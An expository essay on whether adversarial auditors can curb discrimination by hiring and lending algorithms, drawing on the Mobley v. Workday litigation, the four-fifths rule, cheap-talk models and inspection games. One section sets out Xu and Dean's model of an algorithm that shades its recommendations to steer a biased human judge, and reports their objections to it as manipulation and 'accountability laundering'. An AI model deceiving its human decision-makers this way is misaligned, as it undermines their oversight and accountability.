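# Whether adversarial auditing can constrain discriminatory algorithmic decision-making

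## Auditors, deployers and measures of discrimination

An algorithmic audit examines an automated system, or the decisions people make with its help, to find out whether it harms or wrongs anyone. In hiring, lending and criminal justice, the wrong is usually discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. The deployer is the organisation that uses the algorithm. The auditor may be a consultant, a regulator, a journalist, an expert witness or another piece of software. An adversarial auditor has objectives opposed to the deployer's, so it gains when discrimination is exposed or reduced. Such an auditor can succeed by revealing the deployer's decisions or by constraining the deployer, which means changing those decisions, but it often does only the first.

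### Who decides on an application

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a finance degree from Morehouse College, alleges that from 2017 on he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that use human-resources software from Workday, and that every employer turned him down. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there on contract. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California took these allegations as true in deciding whether his lawsuit could proceed. The hour of the rejection suggests that a score screened him out and nobody read the application. But *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a commentary in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, cautioned that automation was still an inference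 to be tested in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

Mobley saw only an advertisement and a rejection, so he could not find out why he was rejected. Unum presumably knew which features it had switched on and what its recruiters saw, but not how the model had been trained. Workday had the software, but in court filings of November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, it describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer turns them on and configures them, and that recruiters choose whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. An applicant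 cannot tell from either outcome whether the employer had enabled one.

Judge Rita Lin had read the complaint differently in 2024. The law firm Seyfarth quotes her conclusion that it plausibly described software "participating in the decision-making process", rather than a tool that applies each employer's criteria by rote. If the plaintiffs are right, one change by Workday could alter decisions at hundreds of employers, whereas if Workday is right, an auditor would have to persuade or compel those employers one at a time.

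*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the screener, which gives each applicant a score, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener by searching past data for the rule that best predicts some outcome. People choose that outcome, the facts about an applicant that the screener may use, and the past cases it learns from. A gap between men's and women's scores can come from any of these choices, from a screener that predicts badly, or from differences that arose before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling. An auditor who has the training data and the objective can test these explanations one by one, and can run the same application again with a single feature changed, which is impossible with a human recruiter. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the law must make deployers keep these materials and open them to examination.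 Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

A person often makes the final decision after seeing an algorithm's score. Parkes and Vohra (2019), in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, point out that a fair score guarantees fair decisions only if that person strictly follows it. They cite an online experiment in which participants were more likely to raise an algorithm's risk assessment when the defendant was Black. An auditor who only gets the score corrected may therefore not change the decisions made about the people being scored.

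### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A rule that no women may apply is a plain case. A harder case is a neutral-looking written test that the employer adopted to keep a group out. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than another without adequate justification, whatever the motive. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department that requires recruits to run at a certain speed. If the rule disadvantages women more than men, the department must show that it is strongly connected to the job. All US civil rights laws forbid disparate treatment, but only some forbid disparate impact, and the disparate impact standard was already under constitutional scrutiny when Kleinberg and colleagues wrote.

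In July 2024, Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims go forward but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

The two definitions also require different evidence. To detect disparate treatment, an auditor compares closely matched cases, for instance by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Economists and sociologists have run many such "audit studies". To detect disparate impact, the auditor needs the outcomes of many real applicants, together with their race, sex or age, which may be missing from the data. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery contain no ages.

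Proxies make the definitions harder to separate. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday answered that its technology looks only at job qualifications and never at protected traits, which could be true even if the software does screen people out in this way.

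### Why deployers discriminate

Economists classify discrimination by its cause, which affects what an auditor can achieve. In the taste-based model, which Gary Becker published in 1957, an employer dislikes hiring members of a group although they are as productive as anyone else. The employer hires a member of the group only if $p - w \geq d$, where $p$ is the value of what the worker produces, $w$ is the wage and $d$ is the employer's distaste, expressed in money. It therefore turns away people who would have earned it a profit. The main objection, recounted in Onuchic's *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2023), is that employers without the distaste should earn more and eventually take over the market. Economists have since answered with models in which looking for a job takes time. Workers who expect some employers to refuse them will settle for less, so even unprejudiced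 employers offer them lower wages.

Statistical discrimination needs no dislike at all. In the model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, the employer cares only about productivity but sees an imperfect signal of it, say a test score $s$, and uses group membership as a second signal. If group $j$ has average productivity $\mu_j$, the employer's best estimate for an applicant is a weighted average:

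$$E[p \mid s, j] = \gamma s + (1-\gamma)\mu_j$$

The weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the score (for simplicity, it is the same here for both groups). Suppose the group averages are 60 and 50, and one applicant from each group scores 70. The employer rates them at 65 and 60 if $\gamma = 0.5$, but at 69 and 68 if $\gamma = 0.9$, because it gives the group average less weight when the score is more reliable.

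An auditor has to raise the cost of discriminating to change the behavior of Becker's employer, who already knows that the rejected applicants are productive and has chosen to bear the existing cost. Phelps's employer wants to know more about applicants, so an auditor who supplies a better test can narrow the gap without threatening anyone. The employer may also be wrong about $\mu_j$, in which case good data can correct the belief. Onuchic reviews models of this inaccurate statistical discrimination. If the belief is accurate and no better test exists, more information won't help, and the auditor again needs a way to impose a cost.

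A trained screener resembles Phelps's employer more than Becker's. It will use any input that helps prediction, including proxies for race or age, but it has no distaste for anyone. Human distaste can still influence it through training, because a screener trained to predict managers' past ratings will reproduce any prejudice in them.

Accurate group averages are a weak legal defence for discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the ban on disparate treatment covers both taste-based and statistical discrimination, even when the statistics are convincing. But Parkes and Vohra write that US law permits some statistical discrimination if the decision-maker can prove that decisions based on other information would be worse. Kleinberg and colleagues are probably more reliable on rules that use race or sex directly, because they base their claim on Supreme Court rulings. The exception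 Parkes and Vohra describe sounds closer to the justification an employer may offer for a practice with a disparate impact.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the deployer selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. OFCCP's *Employee Selection Procedures*, guidance from the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, gives the example of a 0.50 ratio for women, meaning the employer selects women at half the rate of men. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted the guidelines on August 25, 1978, according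 to the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*.

San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example* describes an employer that selects 40 of 100 male applicants, a rate of 0.40, and 30 of 50 female applicants, a rate of 0.60. The impact ratio for men is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. The employer fails the test because the men's rate would have to be at least 0.48 to reach four-fifths of the women's rate.

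The employer could reach the 0.8 threshold in several ways. It could select eight more men. It could reject five of the women it had selected, which lowers their rate to 0.50 and raises the ratio to exactly 0.8. Or it could word its advertisement so that 17 of the unsuccessful men never apply, which raises the men's rate to 40 out of 83 and the ratio to just above 0.8. Only the first option gets more men hired. An auditor who watches only the ratio would record the same improvement each time, which is one reason to distinguish finding discrimination from reducing it. Parkes and Vohra make the general point that such metrics tend to be narrow and to have effects that are hard to anticipate.

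Small numbers cause trouble as well. If an employer picks three of five women and two of five men, the ratio is 0.67, and one more man brings it to 1. Pooling is a subtler problem, and it bears directly on vendors, whose software serves many employers at once. Take two invented employers, each of which treats men and women identically:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
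|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 80 (0.50) | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 8 of 80 (0.10) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 42 of 100 (0.42) | 18 of 100 (0.18) | 0.43 |

The pooled figure looks like evidence of discrimination only because most of the women applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. With different numbers, pooling could instead hide a real gap.

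The parties in *Mobley* are disputing a related legal question. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed together because Mobley had alleged one unified policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday had objected that the tool's effects could vary between employers, for example if it trained itself on each employer's workforce. The court rejected that objection at that stage (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Workday has since asked Lin to separate the claims again.

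### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Writers on audits use the word "adversarial" in two senses. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* uses it to distinguish audits by access. In an internal or second-party audit, independent auditors work with the system's developers, who supply the data. In an adversarial or third-party audit, an outside party or community works without the developers. Because their access is restricted, these outsiders can start only once the system is in use and its effects are visible, and Eticas does not expect them to reach a conclusive assessment of the whole system. When Eticas audited VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, it could not get the database of intimate partner violence. It used a public record of homicide victims instead, and reached affected women through the Ana Bella Foundation, a civil society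 organisation.

"Outside audit" is a better name for this, because it leaves open what the auditor wants. In the other sense, an adversarial auditor is one whose objectives oppose the deployer's, and such an auditor need not be an outsider. The plaintiffs' expert in *Mobley* works for people who gain if the court finds discrimination, but worked with data from discovery. A deployer might even hire such an auditor itself, by giving a firm the model and paying a bonus for every discriminatory pattern the firm finds.

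An auditor can also be an outsider without having a stake against the company, like a doctoral student who scrapes a job site and would publish either result. An outside auditor who hopes the company will become a client next year has a reason to go easy on it. Many audits are adversarial in neither access nor objectives, such as the rigorous testing Workday says it does on its own products. A civil rights group that sends matched applications to an unwilling employer is adversarial in both. An auditor's access limits what it can see, and its objectives affect how hard it looks and what it chooses to report.

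### Three roles for an auditor

An auditor gains no power over a deployer by having access to its system or by taking an adversarial approach. Eticas expects outside audits to prompt developers to fix problems and to help regulators and the public ask the right questions, so it relies on others to make the fixes. The effect of a finding depends on who receives it and what they can do about it.

Some auditors report their findings to the deployer, which decides whether to act on them. Such advice works only by changing what the deployer believes about its applicants, its algorithm or its legal exposure. Most internal audits in Eticas's sense are probably advisory. An adviser can be adversarial, but the deployer then has reason to doubt the advice.

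Other auditors report to a third party, such as a regulator or a court, and the deployer must deal with whatever it does. This process can be slow, and the deployer can contest it. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and the hearing on whether applicants may sue as a group is set for March 9, 2027. In its filings, Workday attacks the plaintiffs' expert for declining to give an opinion on causation.

Some rules attach a penalty to an auditor's finding, such as a fine, a lost contract or a ban on using the tool. A deployer that knows the rule can weigh the penalty before it decides on anyone, so the threat of an audit may change decisions that no auditor examines. Mistaken findings also do more harm, because a deployer can ignore bad advice but has to pay a fine, even if it has treated everyone fairly.

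## What theory says about an auditor who can only advise

Advice works only by changing what the deployer believes, so an auditor who can only advise must first be believed. Suppose an auditor works out how creditworthy each of a lender's applicants is and tells the lender, which is free to ignore the advice. If the auditor can say anything at no cost and the lender cannot check it, economists call the exchange cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an adviser and a listener want somewhat different things, the adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the listener does better when their preferences are closer.

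### Advice the deployer cannot check

In the textbook version, an applicant's true quality $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the auditor observes it. The lender then makes a decision $y$, such as how generous a loan to offer. The lender loses $(y-\theta)^2$, so it wants the decision to match the applicant's quality. The auditor loses $(y-\theta-b)^2$, so it wants the decision to exceed the applicant's quality by $b$. Both know $b$, which is 0.05 in this example.

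An auditor that reports exact figures would not stay honest. If the lender believed every figure, the auditor would report 0.55 for an applicant whose quality is 0.50 and get the decision it wants. The lender would learn to subtract 0.05, and the auditor would then add more. The auditor can stay honest if its reports are vaguer, because a lie would then move the decision further than the auditor wants.

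Say the auditor reports only "low", "middle" or "high", and the lender responds with the average quality in that range. The auditor will report honestly if, at each boundary $a_i$ between ranges, the decision it wants lies halfway between the two on offer:

$$a_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2} + \frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

This rearranges to $a_{i+1}-a_i = (a_i-a_{i-1}) + 4b$, so each range is wider than the one below it by $4b$, or 0.2 here. If the lowest range has width $w$, three ranges fill the scale when $w + (w+0.2) + (w+0.4) = 1$, so $w = 0.133$ and the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth range won't fit, because the four widths would add up to more than 1.2.

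The lender's three decisions are 0.067, 0.30 and 0.733. For an applicant at 0.10, the auditor would like a decision of 0.15. The auditor says "low" because that leads to a decision of 0.067, which is 0.083 below what it wants, while "middle" would lead to 0.30, which is 0.15 above.

The same arithmetic gives the best case for other values of $b$, with the lender's uncertainty measured as the variance of $\theta$:

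| Gap in aims ($b$) | Most ranges possible | Share of the lender's uncertainty that advice removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

At $b = 0.25$ the auditor's advice is worthless, even though the auditor knows everything about the applicants and the lender knows nothing. Advice can be worthless at any value of $b$, because the auditor has no reason to make it informative if the lender ignores it, and the lender is right to ignore it if it is uninformative. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the outcome with the most ranges if they could agree on one before the auditor looked at any applicant.

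The ranges also widen in the direction the auditor favours. With $b = 0.05$, more than half of all applicants fall into "high", so the lender learns little from a "high" report. It learns most when an auditor known to favour applicants reports that an applicant is weak.

These results depend only on the gap between the auditor's aims and the lender's. The boundaries stay where they are if the auditor wants accurate decisions and the lender wants to mark everyone in a group down by 0.05, so the lender does not believe the auditor any more for being right.

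The marked-down group doesn't gain on average, either. Suppose the lender offers men what it thinks they merit and offers women 0.05 less, and that average quality is 0.50 in both groups, as the lender correctly believes. Its average decision for women is 0.45 before it hears any advice. The advice raises its decisions for strong female applicants and lowers them for weak ones, but the average stays at 0.45, because accurate information doesn't systematically raise estimates that were already right on average. Women can gain on average if the decision is yes or no. A lender that approves anyone it rates above 0.60 would approve nobody if it rated everyone at 0.50, and good advice would get some women approved.

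Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* found laboratory behaviour largely consistent with cheap-talk theory. In the game it tested, an expert recommends one of two actions that both benefit the expert, and the listener can also choose neither, like a shopper who leaves without buying.

A real lender usually knows something about its applicants. Economists had mostly found that an adviser conveys less when the listener has its own information, but Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, found a case in which the adviser conveys more. The percentages in the table therefore don't carry over directly to a deployer that has its own information.

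### Steering a biased judge

An auditor might do better by predicting how the deployer will react to its advice. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) model an algorithm that recommends a number between 0 and 1 to a "judge", their word for any human decision-maker, such as a loan officer. Higher numbers are more favourable to the person concerned. Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm is given the ideal decision and outputs whichever number will lead the judge to it.

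Their main example of a judge's habits is easiest to read in odds, where a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. If $n$ is the recommendation and $y$ the judge's decision, then

$$\frac{y}{1-y} = k\left(\frac{n}{1-n}\right)^{c}$$

Here $k$ is the judge's leniency towards people with the traits he notices, and a $c$ below 1 means he underreacts to strong recommendations. Take a loan officer with $k = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, and an applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying. An honest recommendation of 0.8 has odds of 4, which the officer shrinks to 2, so he puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.67. If the algorithm recommends 0.94 instead, he puts it at 0.8.

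The same approach works on group bias. Xu and Dean describe a judge deciding on release before trial who is more lenient to women. A man and a woman both merit a decision of 0.4. The algorithm recommends 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man, and the judge gives both of them 0.4. This works even if the judge is not prejudiced. Xu and Dean note that he may be relying on what he knows about the average man and woman, which would be statistical discrimination.

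The algorithm can usually work out a judge's habits from past cases, even if all its past recommendations were honest. In the odds model, it needs only two people who looked identical to the judge but received different recommendations, provided the records vary enough to separate the effects of the traits he notices. But the algorithm cannot steer the judge to a decision that no recommendation would lead him to make. If he never goes above 0.6 for some group, for example, it cannot get him to an ideal decision above 0.6.

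All this assumes the judge does not know he is being steered. Xu and Dean also consider what happens if he finds out, and he and the algorithm take turns adjusting to each other. Suppose the judge wants to double the odds for women, and a woman's case merits 0.50. When the algorithm recommends 0.50, he decides on 0.67. The algorithm drops its recommendation to 0.33, which brings him back to 0.50. He notices, works out the true figure and returns to 0.67, so the algorithm drops to 0.20 and, after he adjusts again, to 0.11. Eventually it recommends close to zero for almost everyone, and the judge can no longer tell one case from another.

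If both sides instead choose their strategies at the same time, the outcome is Crawford and Sobel's. The algorithm can tell the judge only which interval a case falls in, with fewer intervals the more they disagree. (Xu and Dean set aside cases near 0 and 1, where even a biased judge and the algorithm nearly agree.)

The steering result also assumes that the judge sees nothing the algorithm doesn't, and that the algorithm knows the ideal decision without error. Xu and Dean acknowledge that readers may find this hard to accept. A judge who watches a defendant testify may have a good reason to depart from the score, and an algorithm that treats every departure as bias would offset the justified departures too. Xu and Dean present their results as an upper limit on what an algorithm could do. Actual influence seems to be much weaker. They cite studies by Imai and colleagues on pretrial detention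 and by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, which both found that risk scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

Xu and Dean themselves also raise the ethical objection that this steering manipulates the judge. The judge still signs the decision and answers for it, while the algorithm's designers get the result they wanted without being accountable, which Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering". The remedy also gives a man and a woman with equally strong cases different scores because of their sex, which looks a lot like disparate treatment. And if the auditor publishes its methods, as most people would want it to, the judge will have the information he needs to undo the steering.

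### Correcting a mistaken belief

Honest advice can do more when the deployer has a mistaken belief about a group but wants to be accurate. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) studies a decision-maker who wants accurate estimates but starts out overestimating the difference between two groups. The adviser has no hidden aims and supplies an average from past data, calculated either for everyone together or separately for each group.

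Suppose a manager believes that men average 60 on a skills test and women 50, and is equally unsure about both figures. In fact, both groups average 60. He expects an overall average of 55 from a large dataset with equal numbers of men and women, but the average is 60. He concludes that he has underrated everyone by 5 points and revises his estimates to 65 and 55, so he still believes that men average 10 points more than women. He would have corrected this error if he had seen separate averages for men and women.

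Removing sex from a prediction would therefore reduce the disparity between otherwise similar men and women if a lender applied the predictions automatically, but it can leave the disparity unchanged or even increase it when a biased person makes the final decision.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test, using each person's age, gender and education and the average score of similar test-takers. Women had actually done better than men. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined rated women lower than men overall, while those who saw separate averages rated the two about equally. These results were preliminary, and the cause differed somewhat from the one in the model. The lower ratings came more from participants misjudging how education relates to maths scores among women and among men than from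 their marking a woman down against a man with the same profile.

The participants also had an incentive to be accurate and no reason to distrust the averages. In the cheap-talk model's terms, $b$ was zero. An adversarial auditor that gives a deployer the same figures has to overcome the suspicion that it chose them to suit its case.

### Opposed advisers and a third party

If one adviser is hard to believe, a deployer could consult two. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both experts know the truth, everybody knows their biases, and the second speaks after hearing the first.

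Two experts who lean the same way are no better than one. An earlier draft of *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan 1999) gives an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The milder expert alone could divide applicants into four ranges, with boundaries at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With both experts, the example's equilibrium also has four ranges, but the boundaries are at 0.006, 0.122 and 0.339, so about two-thirds of applicants fall into the top range. The lender's average squared error is roughly three times as large. A lender would therefore gain nothing by hearing from a civil rights group and then from a more militant one if each knew about the other, though a second opinion would help if neither knew.

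According to the 2001 paper, it is always worth consulting experts with opposing biases together. Roughly speaking, when one exaggerates, the other has a reason to object, so the listener learns something when a claim goes unopposed. A single exchange doesn't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can. The 1999 draft adds a condition that matters for adversarial auditing. Two experts who would each reveal nothing alone may reveal a good deal together, but not if both are extremists, in which case they still reveal nothing.

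These results assume a listener whose preferences lie between those of the experts. A deployer that is itself one of the opposed parties doesn't fit this assumption. A court or regulator that hears from both the auditor and the deployer fits it much better, but the deployer then changes its decisions only because of what the court or regulator can do to it.

Courts also don't have to rely on cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. An auditor who hands over data and code is close to the verifiable end, and one who offers only a professional opinion is closer to cheap talk.

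When a listener can verify claims, a single interested party may be enough to inform them. Suppose an employer's impact ratio is 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, with equal probability. The employer knows which and can prove it to a regulator, but does not have to. If the regulator took silence to mean an average employer, at 0.7, an employer at 0.9 would publish. The regulator would then take silence to mean 0.6, the average of the remaining two ratios, so an employer at 0.7 would publish too. Only an employer at 0.5 stays silent, so the regulator can infer that a silent employer's ratio is 0.5.

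That reasoning assumes a regulator who knows what the employer could have disclosed and is suspicious when the employer withholds it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows that competition between informed parties may be unnecessary with such a listener. With a naive or poorly informed listener, competition is not generally enough to bring out the truth, but it can reduce how much the listener needs to know or suspect if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the example, an auditor with the same records would publish the 0.5 that the employer hid, so the regulator would not have to be suspicious.

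This works only if the auditor has the same records as the deployer. In *Mobley*, Workday says that the data the plaintiffs' expert received contain no ages. Without ages, an auditor cannot calculate an age gap and so cannot disclose one, however strongly it opposes the deployer.

### Why advocates search harder

The advisers discussed so far have their information from the start, but most auditors have to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask whether one neutral investigator or two opposed advocates will search harder. They conclude that the advocates will when the person paying for the search can reward only the final decision, and not the effort or the evidence.

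In a simplified version, a court must decide whether a hiring test is unlawful. There may be evidence that the test harms women without good reason, and there may be evidence that the job justifies it. Searching for either kind costs $1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. If the court sees only one kind of evidence, it rules for that side. If it sees both or neither, it leaves things as they are.

A neutral investigator paid a flat fee has no reason to search, so suppose it earns a bonus whenever the court rules for either side. Searching for one kind of evidence earns the bonus 30% of the time. Searching for both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$). The second search adds only 12 percentage points because the new evidence may cancel out the old, so the bonus has to be about $8,300 for that search to bring in $1,000 on average.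 An investigator that found both kinds would also be tempted to hide one to get the bonus.

The alternative is to hire two advocates and pay each one only if its side wins. Each wins when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which happens 21% of the time, so a bonus of about $4,800 is enough to get each to search. The expected cost of a full search falls from $3,500 to $2,000. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would get the neutral investigator to look for both kinds of evidence, but the two advocates would still do so.

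The advantage disappears if the court can see how hard an investigator worked, or can pay for each piece of evidence regardless of which side it helps. It also depends on both sides being able to search for evidence. An advocate has an incentive to hide evidence that hurts its own case, so the court relies on the opponent to find it. A deployer can often afford a more thorough search than the people it turned down.

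An auditor that directly advises the deployer loses credibility as their aims diverge. Opposition is more useful when the auditor argues before a court, because it gives the auditor a reason to search for evidence, and the deployer's reply lets the court discount the auditor's exaggerations.

### What the deployer already knows

Advice can have the most effect when deployers know little about their own systems. An employer that bought its screening software from a vendor may not know that the software marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history. If the employer would rather hire good people than keep that rule, a credible auditor can change its decisions just by telling it about the rule.

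Becker's prejudiced employer, by contrast, already knows that the applicants it rejects are productive. Verified data or a second adviser would not weaken its distaste, so its decisions would stay the same. The auditor could still tell it something new about the cost of discriminating, such as that a lawsuit is likely, but this would change its decisions only if someone else had the power to impose that cost.

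## What theory says about an auditor whose findings carry penalties

A fine gives Becker's prejudiced employer a reason to stop discriminating that advice cannot provide. The fine's deterrent effect depends on how often someone audits, and an auditor that pays for its own audits will audit less when it expects to find little. Economists study this problem as an inspection game, a model they have also applied to tax evasion, pollution and arms control.

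### The inspection game

A deployer gains $g$ if it discriminates and pays a fine $F$ if an auditor catches it. For Becker's employer, $g$ is what it would pay to indulge its distaste, minus the profit it gives up by doing so. For Phelps's employer, $g$ could be the cost of the better test it would need if it stopped relying on group membership. $F$ depends on the penalty the law attaches to a finding. The auditor spends $c$ on each audit and gains $B$ from each confirmed finding, which could be a bounty, a legal fee or an advocacy group's satisfaction at exposing an offender. We assume for now that an audit always reveals the truth.

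With $g = 10$, $F = 50$, $c = 2$ and $B = 4$, in thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Deployer discriminates | Deployer complies |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | Deployer −40, auditor 2 | Deployer 0, auditor −2 |
| Auditor does nothing | Deployer 10, auditor 0 | Deployer 0, auditor 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the deployer randomizes between complying and discriminating, and the auditor randomizes between auditing and not auditing, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent. Neither can settle on one choice. If the deployer always complied, the auditor would stop paying for audits, and the deployer would then do better by discriminating. If the deployer always discriminated, the auditor would always audit, and the deployer would do better by complying.

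If the auditor audits with probability $p$, the deployer expects $g - pF$ from discriminating and 0 from complying, so it is indifferent when $p = g/F$, which is 0.2 here. If the deployer discriminates with probability $q$, the auditor expects $qB - c$ from an audit, so it is indifferent when $q = c/B$, which is 0.5 here. Ishikawa and Fontanari derive the same formulas for citizens and police in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025). They also interpret the probabilities as shares of a population. In this example, half of employers would discriminate and auditors would examine one in five.

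The formulas hold only if $F$ exceeds $g$ and $B$ exceeds $c$. An auditor with $B$ below $c$ never audits, because $B$ would not cover the cost of an audit even if the audit were sure to find discrimination. Every deployer then discriminates, however large the fine.

### Why a larger fine may only reduce auditing

The fine does not appear in the formula for $q$. If a legislature doubles it, each audit deters more, so auditors need fewer audits to keep deployers indifferent, and the same share of deployers discriminates as before. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

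| | Deployers audited ($p$) | Deployers that discriminate ($q$) | Findings per 1,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Fine doubled to 100 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Auditor's gain doubled to 8 | 20% | 25% | 50 |
| Auditor's gain cut to 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Doubling the fine and doubling the auditor's gain both halve the number of findings, but only doubling the gain reduces discrimination. A regulator that tracked only findings could not tell which change had occurred. It would also see zero findings, seemingly the best result, when every deployer discriminates.

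The result depends on $B$ staying the same when $F$ rises. If the auditor keeps 8% of each fine, it earns 4 from a fine of 50 and 8 from a fine of 100, so doubling the fine does halve discrimination.

Ishikawa and Fontanari find different conditions under which penalties can affect crime. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy peers who have done better. Crime and inspection would rise and fall around the equilibrium forever in an infinite population, but in a finite one, chance eventually leads either everyone or no one to commit crimes. Universal compliance is more likely when penalties are either heavy or barely above the gain from crime, so middling penalties are the riskiest. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty again makes no difference. These outcomes are permanent only because players do nothing but copy one another. A real employer could start discriminating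 even if none of its competitors did, so the simulations are weak evidence that larger fines work.

### Committing to an audit rate

So far, the auditor has decided each time whether an audit is worth its cost. It could instead announce an audit rate and bind itself to it, for example by using a public random draw to select whom it audits. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*, a handbook survey. Von Stengel (2014) extends earlier work by Maschler in *Recursive Inspection Games* and shows that the auditor should commit to the same rate as before, 0.2 here, but that the deployer will then always comply. At exactly 0.2 the deployer is indifferent, and the auditor could make it prefer to comply by auditing very slightly more often.

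This requires an auditor that prefers compliance to discrimination at the rate it announces, and an auditor that cares only about its bounty does not. At a rate of 0.2, it earns an average of 0.4 per deployer if they all discriminate ($0.2 \times 4$ in bounties less $0.2 \times 2$ in costs) and loses 0.4 per deployer if they all comply. It would rather announce a rate just below 0.2, let every deployer discriminate, and collect bounties from almost one in five. If it also counts each deployer's discrimination as a harm of $h$ to itself, it prefers compliance only when $h$ exceeds $pB$, which is 0.8 here.

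Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase infractions when the inspector can commit first. For example, an auditor who can commit first deters everyone when $h = 1$ and the bounty is 4. If the bounty doubles to 8, $pB$ rises to 1.6, and the auditor does better by letting everyone discriminate. The same increase would have halved discrimination if the auditor could not commit.

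Commitment also requires funding other than bounties. Once every deployer complies, each audit costs 2 and finds nothing. An auditor that lives on bounties will be tempted to skip the audits it announced, and deployers who expect this will go back to discriminating. Even with other funding, deployers have to be able to see that the audits take place.

Von Stengel's main model gives the auditor a fixed number of audits to spread over time, and the deployer sees when each one is used. If the auditor has one audit to use within four quarters, and the payoffs are as before, it should audit with probability 1/8 in the first quarter. If the audit is still unused, the probability should rise to 1/7 in the second quarter, 1/6 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The deployer complies until the audit happens and then discriminates in every remaining quarter. On average it discriminates in 0.75 of the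 four quarters, compared with all four without an audit. Rates below 0.2 are enough in the first three quarters because the game ends when the auditor catches a deployer, so a deployer that discriminates early also risks losing its later gains.

### Budgets too small to deter

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a principal that commits to audit rates before a large number of applicants for welfare benefits or credit decide whether to misreport their circumstances. "Adversarial" describes the applicants, not the auditor, so the roles are the reverse of those in an audit of a lender. The calculation of who gains from cheating still applies to a lender, although the applicants have far less power.

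In one example from Das and colleagues, an applicant gains 1 by misreporting and faces a penalty of 4. Everyone misreports if the audit rate is below 1/4 and tells the truth if it is above. At exactly 1/4, any mixture of the two is possible. Das and colleagues assume that applicants at that rate choose whatever is worst for the principal, so the principal has to audit slightly more often. Its payoff jumps from about 0.25 to almost 1.9 as the audit rate crosses 1/4.

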